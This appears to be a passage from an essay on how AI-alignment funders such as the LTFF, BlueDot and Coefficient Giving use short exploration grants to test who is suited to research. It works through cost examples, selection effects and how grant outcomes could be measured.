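Suppose many suited people fail because they are working alone, so the trial passes only 50% of them. As before, 20 of the 100 applicants are suited, each applicant's trial costs $20,000, and each person who passes receives $200,000.

1. The trials still cost $2 million.
2. Of the 20 suited people, 10 pass and 10 are false negatives.
3. Of the 80 unsuited people, 16 pass, as before.
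4. Further support for the 26 who pass costs $5.2 million.
5. The total is $7.2 million for 10 suited researchers, or $720,000 each.

If the trial passes only half of suited people instead of 80%, the cost per suited researcher rises from $525,000 to $720,000. That is still less than the $1 million per suited researcher it costs to fund everyone. Supporting all 100 applicants would cost another $12.8 million and add 10 suited researchers, at $1.28 million each. So the trial is worth running only if the funder values a suited researcher at between $720,000 and $1.28 million. With the more accurate trial, the range was $525,000 to $2.9 million.

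The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much a funder could spend on mentorship. If a mentor raised the pass rate for suited people back to 80%, the funder could spend up to $51,200 on each trial without the cost per suited researcher exceeding $720,000. That is $31,200 more than the solo trial costs, and the funder would also find six more suited people. MATS with a full computing budget costs more than that limit, although much of the computing budget covers research costs that a solo grantee might also have.

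### What to settle before the trial starts

A funder and a grantee can avoid some of these errors by agreeing on a few things before the money arrives, including the question the work should answer. "Am I suited to alignment research?" is too broad for four months of work. A narrower question is "Can I get experiments working and interpret the results, given a problem that someone else thinks is promising?", which also removes some of the luck in choosing a topic. Someone who mainly wants to know whether they can bear to work alone should try working alone, and shouldn't conclude from a bad result that they lack research ability.

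The grantee also needs feedback, preferably from a named researcher in the same subfield who has agreed to read the work every few weeks. The funder's check-ins can't replace this unless the person running them knows the subject. If the researcher is willing to act as a reference, future employers will also learn something from the trial.

The funder and grantee should also agree on a stopping rule. MATS's new Residency is a longer programme for people with their own research or organisation to develop. Applicants to its Incubation track have to describe what they will test in their first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. An exploration grant could use the same rule on a shorter schedule, with a date for the decision and terms for returning the money. Giving up on a project should be a separate decision from giving up on the field. Bloom dropped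 his topic after a few slow months and did his better-known work on the next one.

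## Who gets tested, and what became of them

Exploration grants can only identify suitable people among those who receive them. Recipients are people who heard about the money, could afford to accept it and convinced a funder, and accounts of what happened next mostly cover those who did well. These are selection effects, distortions that arise because the people who apply, receive grants or appear in later reports aren't typical of everyone who might be suited to the work.

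### Who applies

Pay of about 70% of an industry salary keeps some people out, since it is harder to manage on with a mortgage and children than as a recent graduate with low expenses. The wait for a decision can matter as much, because people who have to give notice at work or renew a lease can't easily plan around a long delay. Linch Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the LTFF's median response time at about a month and the average at two months, which he called very bad. One applicant that year had sent two emails over four months and received no reply.

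Almost all grantees were also "enmeshed" in effective altruism or neighbouring communities concerned with existential risk, according to someone from the Long-Term Future Fund who was discussing its grants from 2022 and early 2023. People outside those communities are less likely to hear about the grants and may find it harder to show that they are serious. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) describes a common kind of borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of an Ivy League or similar university, who had often shown interest by joining an effective altruism group or a reading group on existential risk. An engineer who had read the same material alone would need some other way to show their interest.

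Location also affects who gets tested. One LTFF manager said in 2023 that the fund had few grantees from developing countries because it received few relevant applications from them. The manager wanted more, partly because money pays for more projects where living costs are lower. BlueDot's payment restrictions rule out applicants in India and China.

The success rate among applicants is a poor guide to how other people would do. If most grantees are young graduates who already know several alignment researchers, their results are weak evidence of how a 40-year-old engineer in Jakarta would do.

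### Applicants whom others have turned down

Zhang also warned new funders about adverse selection, meaning that a disproportionate share of their applicants are people other funders have rejected. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), he argued that if a fairly well-known project still has no money, there is a decent chance that another grantmaker has looked at it and declined. The reasons may be private, and a new funder may never think to ask.

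Several of Zhang's anonymised examples are failed trials. The LTFF had paid one applicant for earlier research and received neither results nor an explanation. Another had produced mediocre results, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason for rejection on his list. A colleague of his spoke to donors who had funded projects because they felt sure the LTFF would, and found that it had already rejected some of those projects. A funder who doesn't check with other funders could pay for a second test of someone who has just failed one.

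Caution also has drawbacks. Zhang was still looking into a few warning signs about one applicant when another funder made the grant, and he later became fairly sure that none of his worries had come true. He chose his examples partly because they involved risks, so they don't show how often adverse selection happens.

Exploration grants invite some adverse selection by design. Thomas Larsen sensibly encouraged Joseph Bloom to apply for jobs before relying on a grant, but anyone who follows that advice and gets hired leaves the applicant pool. Coefficient Giving's preference for people without equivalent support elsewhere has a similar effect. How much this weakens the pool depends on why employers or other funders turned the remaining applicants down, and AI safety jobs are so scarce that many of the people employers reject will be suited to the research. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy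 also estimated in 2023 that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, so most of them had not been rejected there.

To see the effect of a weaker pool, suppose only 10 of the 100 applicants in the worked example are suited, instead of 20, and the trial is as accurate as before.

1. The trials cost $2 million.
2. Of the 10 suited people, 8 pass and 2 are false negatives.
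3. Of the 90 unsuited people, 18 pass.
4. Further support for the 26 who pass costs $5.2 million.
5. The total is $7.2 million for 8 suited researchers, or $900,000 each.

Each suited researcher now costs $900,000 instead of $525,000. But without a trial the funder would spend $20 million to support 10 suited people, or $2 million each, so the trial saves more per suited researcher than it did in the stronger pool. The trial would lower the cost per suited researcher at any price below $108,000 a person, up from $96,000. The drawback is that only 31% of the people who pass are suited, compared with half before, so the funder has more reason to check again before committing the next $200,000.

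A respondent from Manifund doubted that adverse selection deserved much effort. The respondent argued that a university admitting a class needs a high average, while a seed investor can accept 99 failures for one enormous success, and that grantmaking seemed closer to seed investing. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them yields 600 units. If instead two are worth 1,000 units each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything loses 1,000 units, and careful screening matters a great deal. Exploration grants are probably more like the first case, because a few months of study can waste money and the grantee's time but rarely do much harm to anyone else.

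### What happens when funders ask for evidence

Funders protect themselves by asking applicants for evidence of ability before the trial begins, as the LTFF did and BlueDot still does for its Career Transition Grants. They tend to tighten these requirements when money is short.

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. Zhang and Parikh's borderline graduate, who showed some signs of talent but no exceptional ones, would typically have just cleared 2.0 but fallen slightly short of 2.5. The LTFF estimated that its new threshold at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

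The fund expected to move further in this direction. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) predicted fewer transition grants for people early in their careers, and more for successful mid-career people and those who already had training. By then, more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort were applying to the fund, and these applicants had already completed a supervised trial.

This policy raises the success rate, but each grant reveals less about the applicant's fit. The table uses the original example's costs and error rates and changes only the number of suited people among the 100 applicants.

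| Suited applicants | Cost per suited researcher with a trial | Cost without a trial | Suited share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $900,000 | $2,000,000 | 31% |
| 20 | $525,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| 50 | $300,000 | $400,000 | 80% |
| 80 | $244,000 | $250,000 | 94% |

With 80 suited applicants, the trial saves about $6,000 per suited researcher and turns away 16 people who would have done well, so the funder might as well offer the longer grant at once. The real saving is probably even smaller, because unsuited people who get through a demanding application will be harder to tell from suited ones.

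A very high success rate may mean that the funder chooses well, but it may also mean that the grants test hardly anyone whose ability was in doubt. In the 2023 question session, one LTFF manager said that the main expected benefit of many borderline grants was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, more than the work the first grant paid for. A funder who takes that view should accept many disappointing results.

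### The one public review

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), by Nuño Sempere, an outsider to the fund, is the most systematic public attempt to find out what happened to LTFF grantees. Sempere looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, and judged the outcome against what he thought one could have expected.

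| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. The true figure could be as high as 74%, because there was little information on six of the grants. Those six were larger than average and account for 36% of the money. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than the 48% of grants in his table and closer to the share of money that went to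 successful grants. He found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

Few of these grants were tests of fit. In reply to a reader, he counted only one upskilling grant among them. One of the successes was Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Miles was already doing this work, so the grant wasn't needed to find out whether he could.

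Sempere also noticed that grantees with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He suggested a path in which people first show they can do the work unpaid and receive money later. That fits the advice to start with cheap tests, though it favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Someone who had read his private notes on each grantee found few surprises, and thought that people who followed the field could have guessed most of the results. Hindsight may have made the results seem more predictable than they were. But if people could have guessed them beforehand, the grants paid for some good work but revealed little about who could do it.

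### The retrospective that never seems to have appeared

In 2023 a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund what fraction of its upskilling grantees were doing valuable work in the field several years later. The fund replied that it had nothing public but was carrying out retrospective evaluations, including one of upskilling grants, and wanted outside groups involved to reduce bias. Its informal checks suggested that the grants often helped people get into valuable work, whether or not they stayed in the area they had studied. It hoped to share data within a few months.

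The fund probably never published that evaluation. Its 2024 appeal to donors defended career transition grants at some length, but cited only payout reports and lists of marginal grants, not a study of outcomes. Parikh didn't mention one in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* either. Both were natural places to report the results, good or bad. The fund may have lacked the staff time. Zhang said in September 2023 that competent funders would carefully evaluate their past grants, but that funders in his field weren't very competent.

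Outsiders assessed the fund that year, but they concentrated on how it chose grants. For Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation. They recommended the LTFF partly because it had strong applicants and a good basic process for selecting among them, but they wanted it to record more and better reasoning for its grants. Gaps in those records make any later study harder, because nobody can check whether a grant answered the managers' question if they never wrote it down.

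### Success stories

The fund's appeal to donors suggested that readers think of people they respected in AI safety, especially junior ones, and search for each name together with "LTFF". Someone who tries this may well find several grantees, which would show that some successful people once had a grant, but not what share of grants led to success. Ten admired researchers could turn up whether the fund had supported 20 beginners or 500.

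Coefficient Giving presents its programme through four recipients:

- Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree in machine learning, with a summer of study beforehand. She now tests AI models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute.
- Bryce Cai received support for three to six months of transition into technical AI safety. He took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and now works there full time.
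- Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships. He later worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and is now in AI governance.
- Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with a year of funded research, then received a second grant for a doctorate at Cambridge.

These accounts are useful for showing how a grant can help, but they can't show how often grants succeed, because Coefficient Giving chose the four recipients and doesn't say how many others there were or what they did. They also give little evidence of what would have happened without the money. Cai estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without his grant. Moving sooner is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than starting a career that would otherwise never have begun. Only Cai's grant closely resembles a short trial of alignment research,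 and he dropped his original plan when the internship came up.

People who leave quietly are harder to find, especially when their grants are kept private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees asked the fund not to publish reports about their grants, which totalled $1.41 million, an average of about $27,000 each. One person in the discussion of that year's grants sympathised especially with people very early in their careers who were unsure what they would do next. Exploration grants are meant for such people, so a public search like Sempere's would tend to miss them.

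### The complaint that little came of it

One researcher, who had benefited from early-career funding and taken part in MATS, argued in an online discussion that funders had tried upskilling grants many times without producing any field-changing research. He added that little seemed to have come of the grants that members of his MATS cohort later received. He had no statistics, and considered this only weak evidence because everyone had known the odds were low. He wanted funders to raise the bar for these grants rather than end them.

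He was right to call the evidence small. If one grantee in 200 would eventually do field-changing work, a hundred grants would produce no such work about 61% of the time. The complaint also sets a standard that most professional researchers would fail, and a grant can be a good test of fit without leading to a breakthrough.

Another participant replied that the grants had fallen well short of a serious attempt to support people with original ideas. The participant thought such people would need at least two years with few required outputs, and that experienced alignment researchers, rather than grantmakers, should decide whether to continue the support after following how a person's thinking develops for a year or more. If this is right, a disappointing four months is very weak evidence about someone who wants to work on the deepest theoretical problems. But a two-year test is not cheap.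 At Bart Bussmann's stipend it would cost about $108,000, which is also the most a funder could usefully spend per trial in the example with 10 suited applicants. The longer trial would have to be clearly more accurate to justify its price.

### How to count the people who leave

Measuring success by how many grantees now work on alignment understates the value of a good test, because a trial also works when it correctly sends someone to another career. This measure also counts people who stay in the field but are unsuited to it as successes. In the original example, the trial gives the right answer for 80 of the 100 applicants. If everyone who passes stays in the field, a headcount would show 32 successes, half of them unsuited.

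If a funder judges its programme by how many people stay, a coin toss would do better than the test. It would pass 50 of the 100 people instead of 32, though only 10 of those 50 would be suited and it would be right about only half of the 100. A funder who uses this measure therefore has a reason to pass nearly everyone.

Counting every exit as a valuable lesson has the opposite fault, because no result could reflect badly on the programme. The accurate trial and the coin toss would both score 100 out of 100, since everybody either joins the field or learns that they shouldn't. Even the suited people who are turned away, four by the accurate trial and ten by the coin toss, would appear as successes.

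Cai's case shows how hard it can be to classify a single exit. The grant helped his career, but he left his plan because of a good offer, so it isn't clear that he learned whether he was suited to the work he had planned. A funder could separate these cases with fairly simple records:

- **Before the grant,** the grantee and the funder each write down how likely they think it is that the person is suited to the work, and what the person would do without the money. If the grant couldn't change that decision, it wasn't a useful test.
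- **At the end,** both give a new estimate and the evidence behind it, and a researcher who knows the subject gives a separate opinion. Someone who moves from 60% to 10% has learned something, or thinks they have. Someone still at 60% has learned little.
- **Two or three years later,** the funder contacts everyone, including those who left, and reports how many it couldn't reach. Some of the leavers may have returned by another route and done well, which suggests that the trial was wrong about them. Some of those who stayed may have gone from grant to grant with little to show for it.

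The funder also needs a comparison group, since some grantees would have found their way without help. The best group would be applicants who narrowly missed the threshold. Zhang and Parikh said that the LTFF's scores were imprecise except near the threshold, which is where this comparison needs precision. Changes in the threshold also help, because the fund accepted people with scores of 2.3 in early 2022 and would have rejected similar people a year later. The groups would be small, and some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, but the comparison would still be far more informative than four profiles.

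Grantees may reasonably object to having their disappointing results published. Sempere kept his individual assessments private for that reason, and a funder could do the same while publishing the totals. BlueDot already asks its Career Transition grantees to report what they produced, what they learned and what they will do next, and it may follow up later. If it also recorded estimates before each grant and kept a record of the applicants it narrowly rejected, it could begin to measure how well its trials work.
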